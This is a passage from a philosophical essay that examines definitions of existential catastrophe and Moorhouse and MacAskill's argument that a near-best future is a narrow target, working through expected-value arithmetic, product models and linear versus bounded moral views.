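S and F may also be linked. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, where the risk of existential catastrophe is 2% and F is 19%, or a badly run one, where the risk is 38% and F is 1%. The average value of F is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% in expectation. The loss from an actual extinction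 may therefore be much smaller than one would estimate from the average value of F.

### Which futures fall below the threshold?

Neither Greaves nor MacAskill combines the loss with the shortfall, but the arithmetic needs only her definition and his figures. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than α times the expected value that extinction would destroy. Let e be expected value before the event, and suppose that the event fixes the value of the future at m. Since extinction is worth 0, it would destroy all of e, so the event is an existential catastrophe if

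e − m > α × e, which is the same as m < (1 − α) × e.

If the expected value of the future (e) is 0.08 of the best feasible value, and the loss threshold (α) is 50%, then the cutoff for an existential catastrophe is a future worth 0.04. An event that guaranteed a future worth 0.05 would not count, because it would destroy only 0.03 of the expected 0.08, even though that future falls 95% short of the best feasible value. An event that guaranteed a future worth 0.2 would be an existential eucatastrophe, because it would multiply expected value by 2.5, even though that future still falls 80% short of the best.

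If F is 90% instead of 10%, e is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The cutoff then rises to 0.36, and the event that fixes the future at 0.05 destroys 93% of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%.

| Value at which the event fixes the future | Shortfall from the best feasible future | Change in expected value if e = 0.08 | Change in expected value if e = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 100% | −100% | −100% |
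| 0.05 | 95% | −37.5% | −93% |
| 0.2 | 80% | +150% | −72% |
| 0.5 | 50% | +525% | −31% |
| 0.9 | 10% | +1,025% | +25% |

How far a future falls short of the best one doesn't depend on what we expected beforehand, but the change in expected value varies enormously with those expectations, except in the case of extinction. Two people could therefore agree on exactly how good an AI-managed future would be, yet one could call its arrival an existential catastrophe and the other a eucatastrophe, because they disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

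This is awkward for pessimists. Anyone who thinks most surviving futures fall far short of the best has a low e, so the future's value must fall very low before they can count an event as an existential catastrophe. On MacAskill's figures, an event can permanently fix the future's value at 0.08 of the best feasible, forgoing the other 92%, without any loss of expected value.

Part of the reason is that e already includes a 20% chance of ruin. A guaranteed future worth 0.1 is no better than the average surviving future, but it raises expected value by 25% because it removes that risk. If an event settles what kind of civilisation we have but leaves the risk in place, m has to include the risk. A civilisation worth 0.05 if it survives, with a 20% chance of ruin, gives m = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, exactly the cutoff.

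MacAskill and Trammell apply "existential catastrophe" to events that lock in a future within 0.001 of zero, regardless of what we expected. An event that fixes the future at 0.005 is outside this range, so they count it as survival. But if e is 0.08, the same event destroys 94% of expected value and is an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's suggested thresholds. The probability of existential catastrophe therefore depends on which definition is used.

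Existential catastrophe could instead be defined by the shortfall, so that any future worth less than half of the best feasible one counts. If the average surviving future is worth only 0.1 of the best, most of what we expect to happen would be a catastrophe, even if no particular event caused it. This definition would also merge failing to achieve a eucatastrophe with suffering a catastrophe, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to keep separate. The shortfall is more useful for showing how much there is still to gain.

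### Losses that people already expect

Suppose that humanity's future is either open, with an expected value of 0.5, or closed, with a value of 0.05. If the two are equally likely, expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. If the future then closes, expected value falls to 0.05, a loss of 82%. But if closure was already 95% likely, expected value was 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0725, and the same event causes a loss of 31%. With α at 50%, closure does not count as an existential catastrophe if its prior probability was above about 89%.

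Greaves makes the general point that if a bad outcome is already close to certain, its arrival hardly changes expected value and so is not an existential catastrophe, while escaping it would be a eucatastrophe. In the example with 95% odds, learning that the future will stay open would raise expected value almost sevenfold, from 0.0725 to 0.5. Her problem of old catastrophes is the extreme case, in which the bad outcome's prior probability is 1 and its arrival causes no loss of expected value.

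An earlier event often caused the missing loss. Suppose the chance of closure was 50% until one country gained a decisive lead in AI, which raised it to 95%. The lead cut expected value from 0.275 to 0.0725, a loss of 74%, so the lead was the existential catastrophe and the closure only completed it. As with old catastrophes, the solution is to use the probabilities from before the damage.

That solution works only if prospects were better at some earlier time. If closure has been 95% likely for as long as anyone has had evidence about it, there was no such time. Nobody could then identify an event that destroyed most of the future's expected value, even though most of the value the future could have had would very probably be lost.

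In such a case, the size of the loss can be a misleading guide to what to do. Keeping the future open instead of closed is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 whether closure was 50% or 95% likely, though the prior odds may be evidence of how hard closure would be to prevent.

We could compare the closed future directly with the open one instead of with the average of the two. The loss would then be 0.45 out of 0.5, or 90%, whatever the odds of each future. However, this comparison ignores probability, so it would be a catastrophe whenever an unlikely benefit failed to occur. Greaves's definition avoids that result by using expected value as the baseline, but it treats a loss as small if everyone foresaw it.

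### When expected value is zero or negative

These percentages all assume that e is positive. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, so that raising the chance of survival does good. A commenter on MacAskill's post objected that survival could turn out to be bad, citing wild animal suffering. MacAskill agreed with the main point, though he expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals so heavily that the animals won't affect the total much. He added that successfully preventing a catastrophe is evidence that we live in a dangerous and badly run world, where the future is more likely to be worse than nothing.

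If e is exactly 0, the cutoff (1 − α) × e is also 0. Any event that makes the future even slightly worse than extinction then counts as an existential catastrophe, but extinction itself doesn't, since it destroys no expected value. The percentage lost is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

If e is negative, events that change nothing count as catastrophes under Greaves's inequality, and so do some improvements. For example, if e is −0.1 and α is 50%, the cutoff is −0.05, so an event that raises the value of the future from −0.1 to −0.06 counts as a catastrophe.

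The definition causes trouble even when the expected value, e, is positive but small. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or −0.48. Its expected value is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If the chance of the good future falls from 50% to 49%, and the chance of the bad one rises to 51%, the expected value drops to 0.0002, a loss of 98%. The definition then counts a shift of one percentage point as an existential catastrophe, because the good and bad futures almost cancel out and the expected value was tiny to begin with.

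*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025), an unreviewed preprint, argues that we may have no idea whether the long-term future is good or bad overall. Kruus cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined toward chance about five years out, whereas estimates of the future's value often assume that the average life will be good for between 100 million and 10 billion years. The strong version of his claim, which he thinks may be plausible, is that our evidence is symmetrical between good and bad futures, which would put e at about zero. The weak version, which he thinks probable, is that we are uncertain enough that our calculations should account for the uncertainty.

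The forecasting evidence supports the weak version better than the strong one. Good and bad futures needn't be equally likely just because experts can't predict events a decade away, and people generally try to make their lives go well. But the weak version is still a problem, because if reasonable people can disagree about whether e is 0.08 or −0.02, they can disagree about whether the fraction makes sense as well as how large it is.

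Some people doubt that extinction would be very bad, because humans harm animals. For them, Greaves suggests measuring catastrophes against the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent. Another option is to measure falls in expected value directly on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, without dividing by e. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0002 is then only about 0.01, or 1% of the distance between extinction and the best feasible future. This solves the problem of futures that nearly cancel out. However, if e is 0.08, even extinction is a fall of only 0.08, so a test that required a fall of half the scale would exclude the clearest existential catastrophe.

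### Is a future worth almost nothing a barren one?

A future can be called "near-zero" without being empty or joyless. To illustrate a moral view on which value has no upper limit, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a score of 0.0001 to a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with almost no suffering among animals or digital beings.

The natural reply is that the score is only relative. Someone with $1 million has 0.001% of a $100 billion fortune but is not poor. The hundreds of millions of years on Earth that Ord describes could contain 10,000 trillion lives. If the best feasible future contained 10,000 times as many lives, all equally good, then on the total view the Earth-bound future would score 0.0001, but none of the lives in it would be worse as a result. MacAskill compares our ideas of utopia with Cockaigne, a medieval fantasy land where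 everyone stays young and has plenty to eat. Peasants of that time would probably think that people in rich countries live there now, yet we know how much better things could be.

This answers the worry about the word, but it makes MacAskill and Trammell's cutoff look strange. A score of 0.0001 is within 0.001 of zero, so on that moral view, locking in a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people would count as failing to survive, just as extinction or takeover by a valueless superintelligence would.

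A score of 0.0001 also means that the happy world would be worse than a gamble with a 0.02% chance of the best feasible future and a 99.98% chance of extinction. Someone who finds this impossible to believe should give the happy world a higher score, even if they accept that the score is relative. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say it is not intuitively obvious that we should hope for even a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over a guaranteed future that is truly wonderful in absolute terms, and they think this needs an argument.

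## Why might a near-best future be a narrow target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their argument with a future they call common-sense utopia, the world of a hundred billion free and happy people from the earlier example. Most people would be delighted to get it. People live on Earth or beyond it and can choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered.

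Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could look like common-sense utopia and still lack most of its possible value because of a flaw that the people living there don't notice. It seems natural to call a common-sense utopia at least a mostly-great future, and they call the view behind that judgement "easygoing liberalism". On this view, once people are rich and free to live as they want, it doesn't matter much what they choose, so humanity mainly has to survive and keep getting richer. They think this view is probably wrong.

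The question here is how many futures would be mostly great if people tried no harder than they do today to work out what is best and bring it about. Whether people would try harder is a separate question. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because designers aim for them.

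History gives some reason to expect hidden flaws. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and ranks fixed by birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs for this, not a lack of resources, and say that the wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. They think the present is similar. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being. People who don't care about animals often have other complaints about the modern world, such as the number of abortions, the destruction of ecosystems, or the inequality that comes with capitalism. They need only think that the world has lost a significant fraction of the value it could have had, not that it is worse than extinction.

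The historical evidence is mixed. People eventually recognised that slavery was wrong, and an easygoing liberal can hope that wealth and knowledge will solve the remaining problems. The argument for a narrow target therefore depends on there being flaws that would persist even if everyone were rich and got most of what they wanted for themselves.

### Flaws that nobody would notice

A common-sense utopia might be too small to be a near-best future. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to the solar system. But expanding society needn't make the people already in it any better off, so few of them would want the expansion or miss it if it never happened.

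Even a civilisation that wanted to grow would have to decide how many people to create and how well off they should be. Suppose it can support either 1,000 people with a lifetime well-being of 10 each, or 20,000 people with a lifetime well-being of 1 each. The total view favours the larger population, by 20,000 to 10,000. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up the results. If that level is 2, the small population scores 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 and the large one scores 20,000 × (−1) = −20,000, which is worse than if nobody existed. The length of lives matters too, because a digital mind created for a single task and then shut down might be happy throughout its short life and still have a lifetime well-being below the critical level.

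Digital minds will probably far outnumber biological ones, so how society treats them could matter more than anything else. Humans might own them, as they own software now. Common-sense utopia rules out most of their suffering, but they could still be much worse off than they might have been. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, even if they enjoyed their work, and if death is bad in itself, shutting them down would be bad on an enormous scale. If they instead had full political rights, they would soon be most of the voters and could end up controlling nearly everything. Almost everything worthwhile might then be lost, if there is something distinctively important about human values.

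People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of good experiences, getting what you want, or a longer list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. This disagreement hardly affects what we should do today, since money, health and education help on all three views. But a civilisation that could design minds from scratch would have to choose between them. It might fill the universe with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. That future loses almost everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves. But if only experience matters, a future full of striving and achievement wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss.

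Decisions about space could be especially hard to reverse, because the first wave of settlement may claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach. If whoever arrives first can keep what they find, a tiny group might own most of those resources. Dividing the resources equally would avoid that, but many shares would go to people who had no use for them or who used them to do harm.

The first generation able to fix its values permanently might also do so before it has thought them through. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that society could preserve typical early twenty-first-century values and miss whatever further reflection would have taught it. But values that can still change might drift until they are worthless. A society obsessed with avoiding moral mistakes could become so meddling and risk-averse that it did great harm.

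Future people might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, just as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. They might fill the universe with copies of a single excellent life when diversity was important, or tolerate some suffering for the sake of autonomy when they should have given suffering far more weight.

Future people might also care too little about later generations. Suppose people in 2100 give each year 2% less weight than the one before. They would accept a change that makes the next year better by some amount and every year from 2300 onwards worse by half that amount, because the discounted losses add up to less than half the gain. If the losses last for a million years, their undiscounted total is 500,000 times the gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example in which the losses start in 2250, but that is slightly too early, since at 2% the losses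 would still outweigh the gain.

### Why caution doesn't help

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that we often can't avoid these mistakes by choosing an option that no reasonable moral view would find terrible, because there is no such option. If people settle the galaxy, some environmentalists and people who give priority to preventing suffering may see a catastrophe. Leaving it untouched as a nature reserve doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock will see most of the possible value lost.

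Dividing resources among the possible answers works better for one question than for many. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and half of all resources go to each. If value is proportional to the resources used correctly, the future has half of the possible value whichever answer is right. But with five such questions, if resources count only when all five answers are right, dividing them equally among the 32 combinations achieves only 1/32 of the possible value, or about 3%.

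However, disagreement between moral views shows that no future satisfies everyone, which doesn't prove that the target is narrow. If easygoing liberalism is correct, common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future even if it is bad according to many other views. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion requires several of these issues to matter a great deal on whichever view is correct.

### Multiplying the factors

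Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several fairly independent factors. The total view already multiplies population size by average well-being, so an enormous population is worth almost nothing if its average well-being is close to zero. People who care less about scale might instead multiply happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case a civilisation of happy and free clones would still be far from the best future.

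When factors multiply, one low score can make the product small even if the average is high. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

The main version of the model has five factors. Each is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and its score tells us nothing about the other scores:

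value = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each of the five factors averages 0.5, so the average value of the future is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. The 75th percentile is 0.034, so even a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is barely above average. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the best feasible future in this model at about 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile, but they define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64.

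They don't calculate what share of futures are mostly great, but it follows from their assumptions. If the best feasible future is worth 0.48, a mostly-great future has to be worth at least half that, 0.24, and about 1.5% of futures are. If the best is worth 0.64, the threshold is 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures reach it. To reach 0.32, a future with the same score on every factor would need about 0.8 on each. A future with perfect scores on four factors and 0.3 on the fifth would fall just short.

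Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with two comparisons. Personal wealth roughly follows a lognormal distribution, as we would expect if many independent factors multiplied together to produce it. The second comparison is a person whose life is going well in every way except that they have severe depression or chronic pain. That one problem might leave their overall well-being much closer to the median person's than to that of people with the best lives today.

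Neither comparison is strong evidence. People want wealth for what it gets them, so we can learn little from its distribution about how things that are good in themselves combine. The depression example is more relevant, but the median life's value isn't close to zero. The example shows that one problem can remove much of a life's value, whereas in the product model a single score near zero removes almost all the value.

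### Changing the assumptions

The 0.6% figure depends heavily on assuming that the scores are independent and multiply together. The table applies the 99.99th-percentile definition to some alternatives that Moorhouse and MacAskill don't calculate.

| How the five scores behave | Average value | Best feasible value | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
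| Independent, never below 0.5, multiplied | 0.24 | 0.81 | 8% |
| All the same, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| All the same, never below 0.5, multiplied | 0.33 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them changes the result most. Success on one issue can then make up for failure on another, and most futures are mostly great. The model therefore can't show that the target is narrow unless we already have reason to think that great happiness, for example, can't compensate for a lack of freedom.

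The five scores are probably correlated. For example, a society that reasons well about digital minds will probably also reason well about population ethics. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, each still averages 0.5, but the average value of the future rises from 0.03 to 0.17 because good scores occur together. Even then, 87% of futures are not mostly great.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concludes from this that a single decision-maker could be better than many, even if they would do somewhat worse on each issue, because they at least have a chance of getting everything right. In the extreme case, their average score on each issue could fall from 0.5 to 0.36 before the advantage disappeared. AI systems that ran the whole of civilisation might correlate outcomes across issues in this way. But Forethought also gives reasons not to seek such power,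 including that people are bad at judging who would use it responsibly, especially themselves. The essay generally favours keeping power spread among people with different moral views, so that they can argue and compromise.

Easygoing liberals might say that the model ignores progress, which could raise every score at once. Suppose wealth and better reasoning guarantee at least 0.5 on every issue. The average value is then almost eight times as high, but only 8% of futures are mostly great, partly because the best feasible future has improved too. Measured against the old best, the figure is 19%. If each future also has the same score on every issue, it is 26%. Progress would have to guarantee about 0.87 on every issue to make all of those futures mostly great. That might happen with problems that wealth can solve, such as disease, but it is much harder to see how wealth would help people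 work out whether to create more of themselves.

We can also drop the assumption that every issue matters. If each of the five has only a 50% chance of mattering on the correct moral view, and the scores are otherwise independent, the chance of a mostly-great future is about 18%. That is about thirty times higher than in the original model, but a future chosen at random would still probably fall short. The claim that most futures miss the target therefore holds even with considerable doubt about the list of flaws, though the claim that almost all of them do needs much stronger assumptions.

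### Why eutopia feels close

A mostly-great future can seem to need only peace and plenty, even if the target is small. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to get used to improvements in their lives. Someone thinks their life would be almost perfect if they had some particular thing, then gets it and notices what else is missing. People overestimate how much a goal just within reach will give them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the same thing happens with whole societies. If we lived in common-sense utopia for a while, we would agree that it was far better than the present, but also see a lot of room for improvement. This could happen repeatedly, until we realised that a near-best future had been much further away than we thought.

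This explains why our first impression might be wrong, but it doesn't show that the later one would be right. People who get used to a wonderful life may be failing to appreciate it, and their dissatisfaction would then reflect their psychology rather than how much better the world could be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that the comparison suggests people will always notice what is missing, whereas many of the flaws on their list would leave everyone content. Hardly anyone today feels that society is worse for not having more people. Future people might even engineer themselves or their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. People's contentment or discontent is therefore weak evidence of how close a future is to the best.

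### Objections to the model

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series, objects that factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future worse than nothing, which people could easily create, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or ignoring the interests of digital minds. If so, giving humanity more power could do harm. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online Q&A about the series, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely.

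Futures worse than extinction are hard to add to the model because two negative scores multiply to make a positive one, so a future with two moral disasters could get a positive score. One solution is to let only one factor fall below zero, such as the balance of happiness over suffering. If it ranges from −1 to 1 and the other four still range from 0 to 1, half of all futures are worse than extinction, and a larger scale makes those futures worse still. Near-best futures are no easier to reach in this version, but the average value of the future is zero, so an existential catastrophe can't be defined by the fraction of expected value it destroys.

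The same review argues that if there are hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. On the product model, the average falls that low with only about 66 factors. However, this compares the average with a perfect score on every factor, while Moorhouse and MacAskill's best feasible future is a percentile, whose value also falls as we add factors. With 66 factors, the average future is worth about 0.3% of one at the 99.99th percentile. With 200 factors, a few even rarer futures contribute nearly all of the average, which puts it above the 99.99th percentile and makes the scale of little use.

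In the discussion thread, a reader who accepts that the target is narrow asks why anyone should aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a remote island. The reader instead compares society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. The reader thinks the ship will probably miss the island, and would rather improve it so that it reliably moves towards better waters. This is an objection to a strategy more than to the model. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale counts partial improvements in full, so it doesn't require an all-or-nothing attempt.

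The researcher Carl Shulman makes a more serious criticism of inferring from the model that there is a lot to gain by improving the future. If value depends on getting a great many things right, the future will probably be far below its best, but any particular intervention will leave most of the other factors wrong. Someone could multiply the value of the future by ten and only raise it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum. Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get things right systematically. In those worlds the priority is to prevent anything, such as a permanent dictatorship run by a human or an AI, from disrupting a success that would otherwise happen.

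His point is weaker when there are only five factors, since getting one of them completely right doubles the average value. But even then, a small chance of getting things right systematically can account for most of the expected value, as the small chance of settling the galaxy did for Bostrom. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth 0.9, and otherwise the future will be worth 0.05, which is about the average in the five-factor model relative to its best feasible future. Losing the 10% chance would cut expected value from 0.135 to 0.05. That is a 63% loss, which counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%.

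## Which moral views make the target narrow?

The product model starts from a list of possible flaws, so anyone who thinks the flaws matter little can reject its result. In the second half of *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue from the structure of moral views instead. They ask how the value humanity can achieve depends on the resources it controls, and whether mostly-great futures would be common if people tried no harder than today to bring about the best outcome. A view is fussy if such futures are very unlikely by its standards (a probability below 1%, say). The more likely they are, the more easygoing the view is.

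Moral views differ on whether achievable value has a ceiling. If it doesn't, doubling humanity's resources could double the value it can achieve, or raise it by a larger or smaller factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it very implausible that value grows faster than resources, because it would then be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, which they think share nearly all the problems of views with a ceiling and of views without one. This leaves linear views, on which achievable value grows in proportion to resources, and bounded views, on which it has a ceiling.

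### Linear views

On a linear view, each region of space and time adds its own value to the total, regardless of what happens elsewhere. The total view is the standard example, since a second galaxy full of equally happy people adds as much value as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies humanity could ever affect at 20 billion. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, assuming nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use.

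Size isn't enough, because a civilisation can also use its galaxies badly. If the best feasible future uses nearly all the resources in nearly the best way, then on a linear view

value of a future ≈ (share of resources used) × (average value per unit of resources, as a fraction of the best use's).

In a mostly-great future, the fraction of galaxies used multiplied by the fraction of their best possible value achieved must be at least 0.5. A civilisation that used 80% of the galaxies would have to achieve at least 62.5% of their best possible value, and one that used less than half would fall short even if it used them perfectly.

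However, the best feasible future may not be that good, because it is defined as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go. If the chance of using almost everything almost perfectly is below 1 in 10,000, the benchmark is a lesser future, and ordinary futures score better against it. If the 99.99th-percentile future achieved 1% of the value physics allows, a future that achieved 0.5% would count as mostly great. The argument therefore works only if a near-perfect future has a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. It might, if some people in the future set out to do as much good as they can.

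MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether a view such as classical utilitarianism would stay linear in practice. Its followers might care most about the chance of creating infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to that chance. Or they might bargain with whoever is running our universe as a simulation, if anyone is, or with distant civilisations they can't contact, by reasoning about what each side would do for the other. They would start with the best trading partners, so extra resources would again matter less. The target would still be narrow, though, because few futures would serve such peculiar goals unless people deliberately pursued them.

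### How far do the best uses outdo the rest?

Whether a linear view is fussy about quality depends on how ordinary uses of resources compare with the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow such distributions, and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes seems to. On a linear view, one arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible outcome contains as many copies of it as will fit. They suggest that this arrangement might be as large as a planet, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss.

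Some of Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence comes from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky thought a person could give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. They doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also cite a preliminary survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, which asked people how many times more intense their most intense experience was than their second most intense. Over half said at least twice, and many gave much higher ratios. But intensity is not the same as value, and people probably can't put accurate ratios on feelings they remember.

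MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi examine the claim more sceptically in *Beyond Existential Risk*, where they call it "Extremity of the Best". They begin with the range of ways in which future people are likely to use resources, and compare two averages:

- **The best uses:** the average value per unit of resources among uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one.
- **The rest:** the average among uses with positive value, leaving out any that reach 90% of the efficiency found at the 99.9th percentile.

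The claim is true, on their definition, if the rest average less than a thousandth of the best.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that the target isn't shown to be narrow by the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because what matters is how people are likely to use resources. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely partly on the flawed argument. In a note supporting their claim about the best uses of resources, they write that most possible uses have essentially zero value.

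A fat tail wouldn't settle whether the target is narrow either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if we are unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail, the distribution we should expect does have one. But the factor of a thousand depends on how fat the tail is and where it ends. Efficiency can be negative, since people can use resources to cause suffering, and this rules out many of the usual fat-tailed curves. Physics also limits how high efficiency can go, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation.

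Studies of perception give some evidence against extreme differences. Under a Weber-Fechner law, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. Perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows such laws, and there is some indication that pleasant feelings do too. If so, a thousandfold increase in whatever causes a pleasure adds only about ten times as much feeling as a doubling. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this may hold within one kind of experience but not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

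People's preferences about gambles also count against the claim. In MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though many may simply not want to die. To avoid that problem, they imagine a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life so far and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. The two options would be equally good if the best possible experience were a thousand times better than your best so far. Most people would presumably prefer the guarantee, or at least not clearly prefer the gamble, which suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better.

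These intuitions come from humans, who evolved to survive rather than to be happy. An animal can be killed within minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but it can't gain as much in that time. MacAskill and Assadi think this explains why it is easier to cause humans terrible pain than rapturous joy, and suggest that other minds could feel joys as good as our worst agonies are bad. So we may be reluctant to gamble only because we can't imagine joys that great.

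The evidence so far rests on the assumption that only experience matters. If well-being consists of getting what you want, we have to decide whether a being with enormously strong desires gains more from satisfying them than we gain from satisfying ours. If beauty and knowledge are good in themselves, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic.

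Their agnosticism weakens the narrow-target argument less than one might expect. A linear view can be fussy even if the ratio is only two or three, because a civilisation that uses every galaxy still falls short of a mostly-great future if its average use is less than half as good as the best. The perception studies and the imagined gamble don't rule out ratios that small. The ratio matters much more for how far short a typical future falls. At a ratio of three, a civilisation that filled the universe with ordinary good lives would score 0.33, and at a thousand it would score 0.001.

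### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Linear views have consequences that many people find absurd. For example, on a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009, while common-sense utopia is worth about 10⁻²² because it occupies about one of the 10²² star systems humanity could reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that there is something intuitively wrong with valuing such a small chance so highly.

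A ceiling on value avoids this result. If common-sense utopia has 80% of the highest possible value, a tiny chance of a better future can't be worth more than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Assadi give a simple example of a bounded view, on which we add up everyone's well-being and apply to the total a function that always rises but never passes some limit. Any such view might seem easygoing, since many different futures would come close to the limit.

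Whether a ceiling on value makes the target narrow depends on what the ceiling applies to. Suppose the value of the whole universe is x/(x + 1), where x is the total well-being in it, so that value can approach 1 but never reach it. If humanity is alone and could create at most 9 units of well-being, using all its resources gives a value of 9/10 = 0.9. Using half of them gives 4.5/5.5 = 0.82, which is 91% as much. If alien civilisations have already created a million units, however, the universe is so close to the ceiling that humanity can add hardly anything. Using half its resources then adds 50.0002% of the value that using all of them would, because the curve is almost straight over such a small change.

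Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are probably in the second situation. According to leading cosmological theories, the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite, so it very likely contains many other civilisations. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would then make near-best futures no easier to reach than on a linear view.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about aliens. Someone who thinks humanity is alone, or nearly so, could hold this kind of bounded view and still be easygoing. The view also makes the value of settling a galaxy depend on how many happy beings live in places we will never see, which is strange. MacAskill and Assadi call this dependence absurd and count it against bounded views in general.

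### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

We can avoid the dependence on aliens by applying the ceiling to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this kind of view, we care about what happens inside our bubble regardless of how many other bubbles there are.

The ceiling can't be too high or too low. If it is extremely high, humanity can never get near it, and achievable value is again almost proportional to resources. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that if we had nearly reached the ceiling already, little value would be left to gain, and extinction would lose much less.

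Views like this can also favour a policy whose best and worst outcomes for the universe are both worse than those of an alternative. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and that humanity's contribution counts in full up to 6 and adds nothing beyond that. A cautious policy adds 4 in either case, so the universe is worth 4 or 14. A bold policy adds 15 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 5 if the rest is worth 10, so the universe is worth 15 or 5. Equal chances of 5 and 15 are better than equal chances of 4 and 14, so the bold policy is better for the universe. But if we count only humanity's contribution, the cautious policy scores 4 and the bold one scores (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5. Preferring the cautious policy violates stochastic dominance, which Moorhouse and MacAskill treat as a major problem.

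Anyone willing to accept that result still has to decide how to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. They can count them separately, by applying the ceiling to the goods, doing the same kind of thing to the bads, and then adding the two results. Or they can count them jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods first and applying the ceiling to what is left. If v is the bounded function, g the amount of goods and b the amount of bads, then

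separate counting: value = v(g) + v(−b)

joint counting: value = v(g − b).

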